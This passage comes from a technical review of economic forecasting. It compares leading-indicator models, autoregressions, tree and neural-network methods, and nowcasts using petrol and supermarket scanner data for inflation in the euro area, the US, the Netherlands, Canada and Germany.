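| GDP growth | 1 to 4 | 4 of 10 | 2.26 |
| GDP growth | 1 to 8 | 3 of 9 | 1.78 |

(One of the three wins for GDP growth over eight quarters is a tie to two decimal places.)

By number of wins, the autoregression was hard to beat one quarter ahead for inflation but not for GDP growth. Indicators did best for inflation over a horizon of one year, a result Banerjee and colleagues called encouraging. Although the indicators won 7 of 10 periods over that horizon, their overall RMSE was 8% higher than the autoregression's, almost entirely because of the forecasts for 1991, when their RMSE-4 was 2.93 and the autoregression's 0.85. A central bank that had adopted the procedure in 1990 would have made those large errors in its first year. Without 1991, the indicators' RMSE would have been 15% lower than the autoregression's.

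The lead for GDP growth one quarter ahead also depends on a few large errors. In early 1993 the autoregression missed by 6.4 percentage points and the indicator by 4.9. In early 1997 the indicator missed by 4.1 points and the autoregression by only 0.9. In the other eight years, the indicator was more accurate six times, and its RMSE was about 30% lower.

In the ex post comparison one quarter ahead, where no future values are needed, at least half of the indicators beat the autoregression for GDP growth in nearly 8 of 16 periods. At least half did so in 5 of 16 periods over four quarters and in 3 of 15 over eight. For inflation, the results one quarter ahead were similar to those at longer horizons.

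One likely reason for the difference is that GDP growth is less persistent than inflation. With φ = 0.3 instead of the 0.9 in the earlier example, an AR(1) explains only 9% of the variance one period ahead, which leaves far more for other data to explain. Monthly figures may also contain information about next quarter's GDP growth, which is the idea behind nowcasting.

These samples are very small, however. At one quarter ahead, RMSE-h is the absolute error of a single forecast, so each row for that horizon compares ten pairs of forecasts, all for the first quarter of a year. If the indicator and the autoregression were equally good, a split of 7–3 or wider would happen about a third of the time. The choice of indicator is just as unreliable, because under the same rule it depends on which of about 40 models had the smallest error in one earlier quarter.

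The exercise is also only "pseudo" real time, because the figures include revisions made after the forecast dates. *Leading Indicators*, a survey by Marcellino (2005), describes how Diebold and Rudebusch re-tested the main US index of leading indicators with the data available at each date and found that it predicted much less well. Statisticians had often revised the index based on its past performance.

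In the journal version of the study, Banerjee, Marcellino and Masten (2005) also moved the automated selection and the pooling to the setting without future information, which is a fairer test of both.

### The same question for the United States

The design came from Cecchetti, Chu and Steindel (2000). In *The Unreliability of Inflation Indicators*, they tested 19 popular indicators of US inflation, such as the price of gold, the unemployment rate and the growth of the money supply. They added each to an autoregression with four lags, assumed that forecasters knew its future values, and forecast eight quarters ahead from 13 dates. Compared with the autoregression alone, ten of the 19 indicators made the forecast less accurate more than half the time, and the level of the exchange rate did so all 13 times.

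Gold, oil and an index of industrial materials prices usually improved inflation forecasts, but the estimated relationships had the wrong sign. A one-dollar rise in the price of oil, for example, went with inflation 0.22 percentage points lower a year later. Cecchetti and colleagues saw no sensible explanation for this and put little faith in these indicators.

They also raised an objection to their own test. If the Federal Reserve raises interest rates whenever a reliable indicator predicts inflation, the inflation may not occur, and the indicator will look useless. They thought a two-year horizon might be short enough to limit this problem, since monetary policy acts slowly.

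However, the Blue Chip Consensus, an average of forecasts by several dozen business economists, beat the autoregression in 10 of 13 periods and tied it in one, and the large econometric model of the firm DRI beat it in 11. Over all 13 periods, the RMSE was about 28% lower for Blue Chip and 34% lower for DRI. These forecasts came from February publications, so the forecasters had a few weeks of extra news, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap over two years. Information beyond past inflation was evidently useful, even though a fixed equation with one indicator made poor use of it.

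Banerjee and Marcellino (2003), in *Are there any reliable leading indicators for US Inflation and GDP Growth?*, extended this work with 50 indicators for inflation, 60 for GDP growth, and the same four methods as in the euro-area study. They began by re-running the tests on the original 19 indicators, with PcGets choosing the lags. This changed which indicators did best and how accurate the benchmark autoregression was. Its RMSE-8 fell from 3.19 to 1.76 for forecasts made at the end of 1984, but rose from 2.37 to 3.67 for those made two years later. The autoregression improved in only 7 of 13 periods. Its lag length can therefore matter as much as the choice of indicator.

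With the larger dataset and known future values, the autoregression beat at least half of the indicator models in 10 of 16 periods for inflation and in all 16 for GDP growth. Factors did poorly for inflation and somewhat better for GDP growth. In the euro area the factors had worked better for inflation, so neither pattern can safely be generalized.

Banerjee and Marcellino's results without future information were as follows. They did not report this test for one quarter ahead.

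| Target | Quarters ahead | Periods won by the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| US inflation | 1 to 4 | 3 of 11 |
| US inflation | 1 to 8 | 5 of 9 |
| US GDP growth | 1 to 4 | 10 of 11 |
| US GDP growth | 1 to 8 | 8 of 10 |

The GDP figures are the best result for indicators in either study, and Banerjee and Marcellino (2006), the journal version, kept the conclusion that the procedure is a useful guide, particularly for GDP growth. But the numbers behind that conclusion are puzzling. For forecasts made at the end of 1991, the chosen indicator had an RMSE-8 of 0.56. In the ex post test, which used the indicators' true future values, the best of all 60 indicators had an RMSE-8 of 1.77 for the same two years. The procedure, which did not use those future values, beat the best indicator in the ex post test in 7 of 10 periods. That could happen occasionally, if an error in forecasting the indicator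 offset an error in the model, but seven times is a lot. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The instability of the indicators is the most consistent finding across the three studies. In his survey, Marcellino calls it the biggest problem for this kind of forecasting. For example, Stock and Watson's 1989 index of leading indicators gave large weights to financial variables that had worked very well in the 1980s. These variables were not much help in the next two US recessions, and the index performed poorly in both.

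### What the tests leave open

All three studies use an autoregression as the benchmark, which is not the strongest univariate model for inflation because it has no moving-average term. Banerjee and colleagues mention ARMA models as a possible extension but do not try them. The indicators would probably have done worse on inflation against an ARIMA benchmark.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, compare forecasts of monthly euro-area headline inflation from an ARIMA(1,1,0), a dynamic factor model and several Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast many series jointly and shrink their coefficients.

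| Model | RMSE 1 month ahead | RMSE 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(1,1,0) | 0.334 | 0.760 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.342 | 0.791 |
| Bayesian vector autoregressions | about 0.43 | 1.04 to 1.07 |

The factor model was 2% worse than ARIMA one month ahead and 4% worse three months ahead, while the vector autoregressions were about 30% and 40% worse. The vector autoregressions' forecast ranges also tended to be too narrow, most obviously during the post-pandemic inflation surge. More than two decades after the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, models with extra predictors still didn't beat a univariate model of euro-area inflation at these horizons.

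Better selection methods may help somewhat. *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (2026) tests a method that chooses among 200 quarterly US series, adding predictors only when they pass a strict significance test. When forecasting one quarter ahead, this method beat an autoregression with four lags. However, no method beat a forecast of no change in inflation two quarters ahead, and only one did four quarters ahead, with a mean squared error 1.2% lower.

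The results look much better when the target is average inflation over the next two quarters. The new method cut the mean squared error by 39% relative to a forecast that inflation would stay at its current rate, using only about one predictor on average. Part of this gain probably reflects a weak benchmark, since a single quarter's inflation is noisy. Atkeson and Ohanian's well-known benchmark reduces this noise by averaging inflation over the past year.

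Banerjee and colleagues also say they could not provide a reliable significance test. They had at most 16 values of RMSE-h for each model, and the eight-quarter windows overlap, so one bad year affects two values.

More generally, the standard tests break down when one model is the other plus some useless predictors, because the two models become identical in large samples and the difference between their errors shrinks towards zero. To avoid this, Morico and Stauskas (2025), in *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, compare the two models' errors over partly different stretches of the test period. They applied their tests to one-step-ahead forecasts from a newer dataset with 118 series for the euro area and its main members, and concluded that factors have substantial predictive power, especially around large breaks such as the Covid pandemic.

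This is consistent with the poor record of factors in the earlier comparisons. Morico and Stauskas test whether the factors' true coefficients are zero, but a forecaster has to estimate those coefficients. The estimation error can make forecasts worse even when the predictors are informative, as in the earlier example with ten predictors.

All these indicator models are linear, and none is a machine-learning forecaster in the usual sense, although PcGets does control overfitting. A linear model gives each indicator the same effect in every year, so an indicator that matters only under certain conditions would seem useful in some periods and useless in others. Banerjee and colleagues observed this pattern for most of their indicators. A method that can learn when each indicator matters might therefore do better with the same data.

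## Adding nonlinearity: trees and neural networks on economic data

Trees and neural networks can give the same indicator different effects at different times. For example, a tree can split first on unemployment and then use oil prices only when unemployment is low. Stock and Watson tested small neural networks in the 1990s and found that they gained almost nothing over autoregressions. Since the late 2010s, economists have repeated the comparison with random forests, boosted trees and LSTMs, often with more than a hundred predictors.

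### From past values to a forecast

To forecast inflation h months ahead with any of these methods, the researcher first builds a table with one row per past month. Each row holds the inputs, such as inflation in that month and the previous eleven, and the outcome, which is inflation h months later. The most recent h months don't have complete rows because their outcomes aren't known yet. For a twelve-month forecast made in June 2021, the last complete row has inputs through June 2020 and an outcome from June 2021.

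To grow a regression tree, the software tries every input and every threshold, and divides the past months into two groups using the split that most reduces the squared distance between the outcomes and their group's average. It then splits each group in the same way until the groups reach a minimum size. To make a forecast, it sorts the current month into one of the final groups, or leaves, and uses the average past outcome in that leaf.

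A random forest averages several hundred such trees, so its forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes:

ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Past months that often land in the same leaf as the current month get the largest weights, so the forecast is roughly the average of the outcomes that followed the most similar past months.

Boosted trees start from a constant, usually the average outcome, and add only a fraction η of each new tree's output:

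fₖ(x) = fₖ₋₁(x) + η·treeₖ(x)

With η = 0.05, each tree removes 5% of the error it could remove, so halving that error takes 14 trees. This slow pace lets the researcher stop before later trees fit noise.

### Why trees fail outside their training range

A random forest can't forecast beyond the range of its training data because its forecast is a weighted average of the outcomes in that data. Boosted trees can go slightly beyond that range, but their forecasts also stop rising once the inputs pass the last threshold.

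In an invented example, inflation over eight months was 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.8%. A tree with one split, at 2.2%, forecasts next month's inflation from this month's. Inflation averaged 2.05% after months below the split and 2.63% after months above it. Another tree uses the same split but forecasts the change in inflation, which averaged +0.18 percentage points after months below the split and +0.17 after months above it. Over the next three months, inflation rises to 3.4, 4.2 and 5.1%.

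| Inflation now | Next month | Tree on levels | Tree on changes | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.63 | 2.97 | 2.8 |
| 3.4 | 4.2 | 2.63 | 3.57 | 3.4 |
| 4.2 | 5.1 | 2.63 | 4.37 | 4.2 |

The tree on levels gives the same forecast every month and ends up 2.5 points too low. More splits would help only a little, since no leaf can average more than 2.8. The tree on changes misses by 0.4 to 0.7 points, which is slightly better than the naive forecast. No tree trained on changes in these months can forecast a rise of more than 0.3 points in a month, but its forecasts start from the current level.

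Training a tree on changes in inflation has a drawback at long horizons, because it removes the pull towards the past average that a tree trained on levels has. That pull helps if inflation returns to normal within the year.

### How an LSTM works

An LSTM processes the data one month at a time. Each of its units carries a number, the cell state c, from month to month and updates it like this:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

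Here gₜ is a value between −1 and 1 that the network computes from the new month's data. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old state to keep, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new value to add. Both gates lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the latest data and the units' previous outputs. A third gate sets how much of the cell state each unit passes on, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the units' outputs in the last month.

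If the gates stayed fixed at f = 0.9 and i = 0.1, the cell state would be a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink by a tenth for each month further back. This is exponential smoothing, so any advantage over it has to come from gates that vary. For example, training might produce an input gate that almost closes when energy prices spike for a single month, so the spike barely affects later forecasts.

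This flexibility requires many coefficients. A layer with n units and m input series has 4(n(n + m) + n) coefficients, so a layer with 32 units and two series has 4,480.

### The case for machine learning on US data

*Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) did the most to revive interest in machine learning for inflation. In it, machine-learning models with many predictors were systematically more accurate than the benchmarks for US inflation, and the random forest beat all the other models. A working version in Vasconcelos's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting in high-dimension* (2018), covers forecasts from 1990 to 2015 and fits a separate model for each horizon on a rolling window. Its benchmarks are the random walk, an autoregression, and a model that splits inflation into a slow trend and temporary noise, with the size of both varying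 over time.

The thesis also includes hybrid methods meant to explain why the forest won. One runs a linear regression on the variables a forest picks, and another fits a forest only to the variables a version of LASSO picks. Vasconcelos concluded that both the choice of variables and the nonlinearity mattered.

Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) examined this question much more systematically in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* They used 134 monthly US indicators to forecast industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates. They made forecasts for 1980 to 2017, looking 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months ahead. For prices, they forecast average inflation over the whole horizon. The benchmark was an autoregression fitted directly to each horizon.

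The researchers started with two linear models: an autoregression, and an autoregression with added factors estimated from the 134 indicators. They varied features of these models, for example by making them nonlinear or replacing the factors with LASSO, and compared pairs of models that differed in only one feature. Every model with a given feature counts towards the result for that feature, including the bad ones, so this method avoids much of the hindsight involved in picking the best of several dozen models afterwards.

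Nonlinearity helped most. It added up to 23 percentage points to the share of the target's variance that the forecasts explained, and it usually helped more at longer horizons. Extra predictors also helped, again more at longer horizons. LASSO and similar methods did not improve on the factors on average, and choosing only a few predictors sometimes made forecasts much worse.

The table gives each model's RMSE for inflation as a ratio to the benchmark's. The settings for every model come from five-fold cross-validation, which leaves out each fifth of the training data in turn and keeps the settings that best predict the missing part. Kernel ridge regression, another nonlinear method, forecasts from how closely current conditions resemble those in each past month.

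| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, cross-validated | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| Forest, own past only | 0.975 | 0.927 | 0.909 | 0.956 | 0.998 |
| Linear model with factors | 0.941 | 0.990 | 1.028 | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Forest with factors | 0.936 | 0.907 | 0.854 | 0.868 | 0.909 |
| Kernel ridge, own past only | 0.931 | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.827 | 0.942 |
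| Kernel ridge with factors | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.977 | 0.938 |

One month ahead, the forest with factors is 6.4% more accurate than the benchmark and the linear model with the same factors is 5.9% more accurate, so the nonlinearity adds almost nothing. Choosing the autoregression's lags differently closes nearly half of the gap between the benchmark and these models. At nine months, the linear factor model is slightly worse than the benchmark, while the forest's error is 15% lower.

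The pattern is even clearer for unemployment. The forest with factors and the linear factor model both cut the error by about 7% one month ahead. At 24 months, the forest cuts it by 21% and the linear model by 8.5%.

The kernel ridge rows show how fragile such gains can be. Without other data, kernel ridge is the best model in the table at 3, 9 and 12 months, but adding factors removes nearly all of its lead. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that the type of nonlinearity matters for inflation, unlike for most of their other targets. A forecaster in 1980 could not have known which type to choose. Recessions are another exception, because in those months the linear factor model cut the twelve-month inflation error by 29% and the forest by only 7%.

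These results contradict Stock and Watson's finding that nonlinear models add little. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute the difference to better control of overfitting. This is plausible, since the older networks needed a safety rule to block absurd forecasts.

### Dutch inflation: ridge regression beats the trees

The newer studies report weaker results for trees and neural networks. *Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods* (Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter, 2025) compared 62 models using 129 Dutch and international data series. The models forecast year-on-year headline, core (excluding energy and food), services and industrial goods inflation 1 to 12 months ahead. The forecasts ran from 2010 to 2023, and each model used the previous 18 years of data.

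Their main benchmark, a random walk with drift for monthly price changes, was fairly demanding. They picked it because it was the most accurate of their simple models in 23 of 48 combinations of target and horizon.

The benchmark was hard to beat at short horizons. At longer horizons, gains over it ranged from negligible to 48%, depending on the model and the target. For headline inflation, however, no model beat the benchmark consistently over the full period.

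The trees did worse than in the US studies. Only one, a random forest that also used factors, consistently beat the benchmark over the full period, and before the pandemic the trees as a group were much less accurate. Ridge regression, a linear method, was the best overall. Berben and colleagues concluded that nonlinearity did little to improve forecasts of Dutch inflation, in calm or volatile times.

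How Berben and colleagues constructed the forecasts mattered more. Year-on-year inflation six months from now covers twelve monthly price changes, six of which have already happened. A direct model of the year-on-year rate has to estimate how much those known changes matter. The alternative is to forecast only the unknown monthly changes, with a separate model for each, and add them to the known ones. Ridge regression was the worst machine-learning method with the direct approach and the best when they added up monthly forecasts.

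They also compared the models with the official forecasts of the Dutch central bank, which come from linear models, SARIMA models for more than 200 price components, and some expert judgment. None of the machine-learning models consistently beat these forecasts for headline, core or services inflation. The central bank's lead was especially clear for headline inflation one and two months ahead. Part of this lead comes from information the other models lacked, such as tax changes the government had already announced.

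### LSTMs on US inflation

*Inflation Forecasting* (2025), by a group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tested LSTMs on US consumer prices from 2010 to 2023, at horizons of up to 48 months. It compared them with SARIMA, an autoregression, LASSO, ridge regression and a random forest. The data contain 128 monthly series going back to 1959, and some versions add financial and commodity prices.

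The univariate models beat most of the others at almost every horizon. SARIMA was best at very short and very long horizons, and the autoregression was best in between. LASSO did well three months ahead but got worse as the horizon grew. The random forest was weaker than LASSO at short horizons but steadier. The LSTMs did poorly at short horizons, but at 24 months they beat the other machine-learning models and came close to the univariate ones. SARIMA's errors still had some seasonal pattern, so a better specification might have improved its forecasts further.

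The group left the LSTM out of the one-month comparison because its results changed too much between training runs. This instability counts against the LSTM, since a forecast that depends heavily on random starting values would be hard to use in practice, although averaging several runs might help.

Earlier work on LSTMs is only a little more favourable. *Inflation Forecasting* cites Almosova and Andresen (2023), whose LSTM used only past US inflation, slightly outperformed an autoregression and did about as well as SARIMA. It also cites Paranhos (2024), who gave LSTMs many predictors and found that they did not beat SARIMA or a Bayesian vector autoregression, particularly at short horizons.

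### Canada: a clear win for ARIMA at one month

Agyekum (2026), in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, compared six models on Canadian year-on-year inflation. The data cover only 172 months, from January 2012 to April 2026, and the first training sample ends in August 2020. The models include XGBoost, a program for boosted trees; a GRU, which is a simplified LSTM; and a vector autoregression (VAR) of inflation and unemployment. The tree models use twelve lags of inflation, twelve lags of unemployment and indicators for the calendar month.

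The table gives the RMSE in percentage points, from 57 forecasts at the three shorter horizons and 45 at twelve months.

| Horizon | ARIMA | VAR | Random forest | XGBoost | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.486 | 0.570 | 1.123 | 0.920 | 0.964 | 0.648 |
| 3 months | 1.089 | 1.282 | 1.300 | 1.156 | 1.521 | 1.509 |
| 6 months | 1.783 | 2.147 | 1.315 | 1.294 | 2.647 | 3.050 |
| 12 months | 3.320 | 4.057 | 1.069 | 0.943 | 3.030 | 3.343 |

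One month ahead, ARIMA's RMSE was about half of XGBoost's and less than half of the random forest's. ARIMA's lead over all four machine-learning models was statistically significant. The tree models were about 27% more accurate than ARIMA at six months and about 70% more accurate at twelve.

The one-month result is convincing, but the twelve-month result is not. The trees' errors were about as large at twelve months as at one, which would be strange for any real forecast during an inflation surge. Canadian inflation peaked at 8.1% in June 2022. A twelve-month forecast for that month can only use outcomes up to June 2021, and inflation had not exceeded 3.6% between January 2012 and then. Since a forest can't forecast above its highest training outcome, its forecast must have been at least 4.5 points too low. If the 45 forecasts begin in September 2021, as the test period implies, applying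 the same calculation to every month of the surge gives an RMSE of at least 1.7, even if all the other forecasts were perfect. That is above the 1.07 Agyekum reports.

A common mistake that would explain this is to train on every row whose inputs date from before June 2021, even though the outcomes in those rows run until May 2022. The forest's training data would then contain the surge it is supposed to forecast. Agyekum states that each model used only data available at the time, so any such leak would be accidental, and only the code could confirm it. The same mistake would also make the trees look more accurate at six months, but it can't occur at one month, because the last outcome is already known when the forecast is made.

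The three-month results contain another inconsistency. The significance test favours XGBoost over ARIMA, although XGBoost has the higher RMSE. Both calculations use squared errors, so for the same months they must rank the two models the same way.

### Does the winner change with the horizon?

Many papers report that simple models forecast better at short horizons and machine learning does better at long ones. The table compares the inflation results of five studies. The Brazilian study also appears in Vasconcelos's thesis.

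| Study | Data | Benchmark | One month ahead | About a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goulet Coulombe and colleagues | US, 1980–2017 | Autoregression | Forest with factors 6% better | Forest with factors 13% better |
| Vasconcelos | Brazil | Autoregression | LASSO better, up to four months | No gain from LASSO or factors |
| Berben and colleagues | Netherlands, 2010–2023 | Random walk with drift | Little or no gain | Large gains, except for headline inflation |
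| *Inflation Forecasting* | US, 2010–2023 | SARIMA and autoregression | SARIMA best | Univariate models best |
| Agyekum | Canada, 2020–2025 | ARIMA | ARIMA far better | Trees far better, but doubtful |

Only the Dutch and Canadian studies show the usual crossover, in which univariate models win at short horizons and machine learning wins at longer ones, and the Canadian evidence for machine learning's later lead is weak. In the older US study, the machine-learning model was ahead at both horizons, and its lead widened at the longer one. In the newer US study, the univariate models stayed ahead. In the Brazilian study, the order was reversed, with LASSO winning only at short horizons, but that study did not include survey expectations. When the thesis added them and used only the data available at the time, at least one model with many predictors beat the simple models at every horizon up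 to about eleven months.

Berben and colleagues review equally varied results for other countries. In Japan, Maehashi and Shintani (2020) found that random forests and boosted trees beat an autoregression beyond the very short term, which fits a crossover between short and longer horizons. For India, Das and Das (2024) found that a random forest was much more accurate than ARIMA, but only when the sample included the pandemic. *Inflation in Croatia* compares ten models with four sets of inputs and finds that none is consistently best, though trees do best under some conditions.

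The gain from machine learning doesn't always keep growing with the horizon either. In Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' inflation results, the forest's lead peaked at nine months and had shrunk by 24 months. The forest that used only past inflation had no lead left by then.

### Testing the explanations

Economists most often attribute simple models' strength at short horizons to persistence, which leaves other models little error to remove. This fits the one-month results fairly well. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues forecast price changes over a single month, which are quite erratic, and their models with extra predictors won. The Dutch and Canadian studies forecast the year-on-year rate, which shares eleven of its twelve monthly changes with the previous month's rate, and there the simple models were hard to beat. However, persistence can't explain a win for machine learning at twelve months,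 which requires predictors or nonlinear patterns that stay informative for a year.

Small samples are another common explanation, and a strong one for neural networks. The Canadian LSTM had 32 units and about 4,500 coefficients, and its first training sample had about 90 usable sequences. But the LSTM in the newer US study still did poorly with 50 years of monthly data before its first forecast. In the same study, enlarging the sample by joining random blocks of past data into new histories gave no improvement at any horizon. That is not surprising, since the new histories contain no inflation episodes beyond those in the original data.

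The sample matters less for other methods. Vedder and van de Winkel (2024) repeated the design of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues on much more limited Dutch data, and according to Berben and colleagues, several of the machine-learning models still forecast consumer prices significantly better than an autoregression. Strong shrinkage can evidently make up for a short data history.

Overfitting is related to sample size but easier to check, because it should hurt larger models more. In *Inflation Forecasting*, the smallest of the three LSTMs that used LASSO to select their inputs did best overall. The largest had some excellent results and some very poor ones, as one would expect from overfitting. Forests are much less prone to overfitting because they average many trees, but irrelevant inputs can still hurt them. The one Dutch tree model that consistently beat the benchmark used factors, which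 fits Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' recommendation to condense the predictors into factors before applying a nonlinear method. However, factors made only a modest difference to the Dutch models in general.

Neither sample size nor overfitting accounts for most of the forest's poor one-month result in Canada. A noisy model should be worse than ARIMA in calm and turbulent months alike. Agyekum gives the one-month RMSE for three parts of the test period:

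| Period | ARIMA | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | 0.236 | 0.275 | 0.243 |
| Inflation surge, January 2021 to June 2023 | 0.584 | 1.483 | 1.177 |
| Falling inflation, from July 2023 | 0.360 | 0.493 | 0.530 |

The forest's error was 17% higher than ARIMA's in late 2020 and 37% higher after the surge, so it probably fits some noise. But during the 30 months of the surge, its error was two and a half times ARIMA's, and those months account for more than nine-tenths of its total squared error.

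This matches the invented example. The ARIMA model worked with changes in inflation, while the trees forecast its level, which soon rose beyond anything in their training data. A large part of ARIMA's one-month lead therefore comes from how Agyekum set up the target, not from any general weakness of trees. Running the same forest on monthly changes in the inflation rate would show how large that part is.

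## Using newer data: what helps at the very shortest horizons

The models in the previous sections used official monthly or quarterly figures, which come out late. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the consumer price index (CPI) for May around the middle of June, and the other main US measure, the PCE price index, follows about two weeks later. On 8 May, the latest CPI figure is therefore for March. An ARIMA model that forecasts May inflation on that day has to look two months ahead, although a week of May has already passed.

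Other prices are available much sooner. By 8 May, anyone can look up petrol prices for all of April and the first week of May, and the previous day's oil price. Forecasters call an estimate of the current month or quarter a nowcast, and good nowcasts use data like these. A monthly ARIMA model can't use them, and neither can a neural network or a pretrained model that receives only the monthly series.

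### How one price can move the forecast

Suppose petrol makes up 4% of the price index, and its average price has risen from $3.00 a gallon last month to $3.30 so far this month. An ARIMA model forecasts that the whole index will rise by 0.2%, its usual monthly pace. If everything except petrol does rise by 0.2%, the index will rise by

0.96 × 0.2% + 0.04 × 10% = 0.59%

The forecast of the year-on-year rate also goes up by about 0.4 percentage points.

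Petrol matters this much despite its small weight because its price is volatile. Suppose its monthly changes have a standard deviation of 5%, and surprises in all other prices add up to a standard deviation of 0.1 points. With a weight of 0.04, petrol then contributes 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points. If the two parts are independent, the error variance without petrol data is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, so the RMSE is 0.22. Knowing the petrol price reduces the RMSE to 0.10, for a ratio of 0.45.

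The ten predictors in the earlier example explained 5% of the benchmark's error variance, and estimation noise cancelled the gain. Here one price explains 80%, and the forecaster doesn't have to estimate its effect because statistical offices publish the weights. In practice the gain is a little smaller, since the month isn't over and prices may still change.

### US inflation: Knotek and Zaman

Knotek and Zaman (2015), in *Nowcasting U.S. Headline and Core Inflation*, built a model on this principle at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. It uses only eight data series and works in three steps:

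1. For food inflation and core inflation, the estimate is the average of the last twelve monthly rates.
2. For petrol, the estimate comes from the average pump price so far this month, minus the usual seasonal change. If the month has not started, the model predicts petrol prices from the price of oil.
3. A regression over the latest 24 months relates headline inflation to core, food and petrol inflation. The estimates from the first two steps go into this regression.

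The CPI regression has four coefficients. The short window lets them change over time; with a ten-year window, the errors for quarterly CPI inflation were 25% to 38% higher.

Knotek and Zaman tested the model on monthly inflation from September 2000 to June 2015. For each date, they used only the figures available at the time, before later revisions. This was necessary because revisions to the seasonally adjusted monthly CPI rate averaged 0.08 percentage points in absolute size, which is large compared with the errors of a good nowcast.

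They compared it with a random walk in the monthly rate, a mixed data sampling (MIDAS) regression and a dynamic factor model. The MIDAS regression predicts a monthly figure from daily or weekly data, using a formula with few coefficients to weight the days or weeks. The dynamic factor model condenses 24 monthly, weekly and daily series into one daily factor. The table gives the RMSE for the monthly CPI rate in percentage points.

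| Date of the nowcast | Random walk | MIDAS | Factor model | Knotek–Zaman model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day of the previous month | 0.480 | 0.303 | 0.305 | 0.294 |
| Day 8 | 0.480 | 0.296 | 0.265 | 0.194 |
| Day 15 | 0.366 | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.159 |
| Day 22 | 0.366 | 0.261 | 0.268 | 0.139 |
| Last day of the month | 0.366 | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.133 |

By the end of the month, the nowcast's RMSE is 0.36 times that of the random walk. This ratio overstates the value of newer data, because the random walk carries last month's noise into its forecast and so is a weak benchmark for monthly changes. Knotek and Zaman had no weekly or daily data for core inflation, so their core nowcast is a twelve-month average, and it still beat the random walk by about 18%.

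The change between the first two rows is a cleaner measure because no official inflation figure comes out between the last day of the previous month and day 8. The error still fell by a third over those days, almost entirely because of the first weekly petrol price. In a separate test on quarterly CPI inflation, removing petrol from the model raised its error by 67% in the first half of the quarter and 95% in the second half. By the end of the quarter's first month, the full model also had about half the error of the best quarterly univariate models.

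For core CPI, the more elaborate models did not beat the twelve-month average, even though the factor model included some daily series that could affect core prices, such as the exchange rate. Both models had an RMSE of 0.090 to 0.091 throughout the month, compared with 0.087 to 0.089 for the average. The error for core PCE inflation also barely changed during the month, but it fell from 0.075 to 0.055 once the CPI for the same month came out, because the two indexes overlap heavily.

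### German inflation: supermarket scanners

Petrol is an easy case because its price is public and the product varies little. *Nowcasting consumer price inflation using high-frequency scanner data* (Beck, Carstensen and colleagues, 2023; later European Central Bank working paper 2930) applies the same approach to food and household goods. It uses data from about 30,000 German households that scan their purchases at home, around 30 million observations a year. The researchers turned these into more than 180 weekly price indexes for products such as butter and coffee beans, which together cover about 12% of the consumer basket. They added weekly fuel prices and daily prices for package holidays.

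Beck and colleagues nowcast the year-on-year rate on days 7, 14, 21 and 28 of each month from January 2016 to December 2022. Their benchmark is an autoregression for each product's monthly price change, with up to twelve lags and adjustments for the month, Easter and Pentecost. This is a fairly demanding univariate benchmark, and it was the best overall of the simple models they tried, including random walks.

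For many individual fruit, vegetable and dairy products, a regression on the weekly index had an RMSE 40% to 60% lower than the benchmark's. For sweet peppers, the regression's RMSE was 0.51 times the benchmark's on day 7 and about 0.56 times afterwards. The ratio rose because the statistical office publishes last month's detailed figures around the middle of the month, and the benchmark then has to forecast only one month ahead instead of two.

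The gain depended on how well the scanner index matched the official one. On average, the weekly data helped once the correlation between the two monthly rates exceeded 0.4. The benchmark was more accurate for non-energy industrial goods, such as clothing and furniture, where only 39 of the 302 products had a scanner index.

Beck and colleagues forecast whole product groups with four linear machine-learning methods: LASSO, ridge regression, the elastic net (which combines the LASSO and ridge penalties) and the sparse-group LASSO, which can drop all the weekly readings for a product at once. The methods cut forecast error for processed and unprocessed food by 15% to 25%. No method was best in every case, but the sparse-group LASSO was clearly the most accurate for processed food, the group with the most scanner indexes.

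The simplest way to nowcast headline inflation with the weekly data was to nowcast each product separately and add up the results using the official weights. For products without weekly data, which include nearly all services, the nowcast came from the benchmark autoregression. This method reduced the headline error by 18% on day 7 and by close to 32% later in the month. The error for energy fell by 47% on day 7, so fuel prices probably account for much of the early gain.

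### Fresher data or a better model?

The German study also helps separate the effect of newer data from the effect of the method, because it compared a simple and a complex method on the same data. The simple method added up separate nowcasts for each product. The complex one used a LASSO to predict each broad component of inflation, such as energy or processed food, directly from all the relevant weekly series. The LASSO did worse for most components and slightly worse for headline inflation. A simpler version of the product models, which replaced the weekly readings with one monthly average, did slightly better than the original product models.

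Beck and colleagues think the LASSO did worse because it has to estimate how much each product matters, which the official weights already show. Their sample was too short and unstable to estimate these effects well, and the resulting noise outweighed any benefit. The LASSO was slightly ahead before the pandemic but lost its lead during the energy shocks of 2022 and other turbulent months. The gap might have been narrower if the comparison had used the sparse-group LASSO instead of the plain one, since the sparse-group version had done better for processed food, the component where the LASSO lost most clearly.

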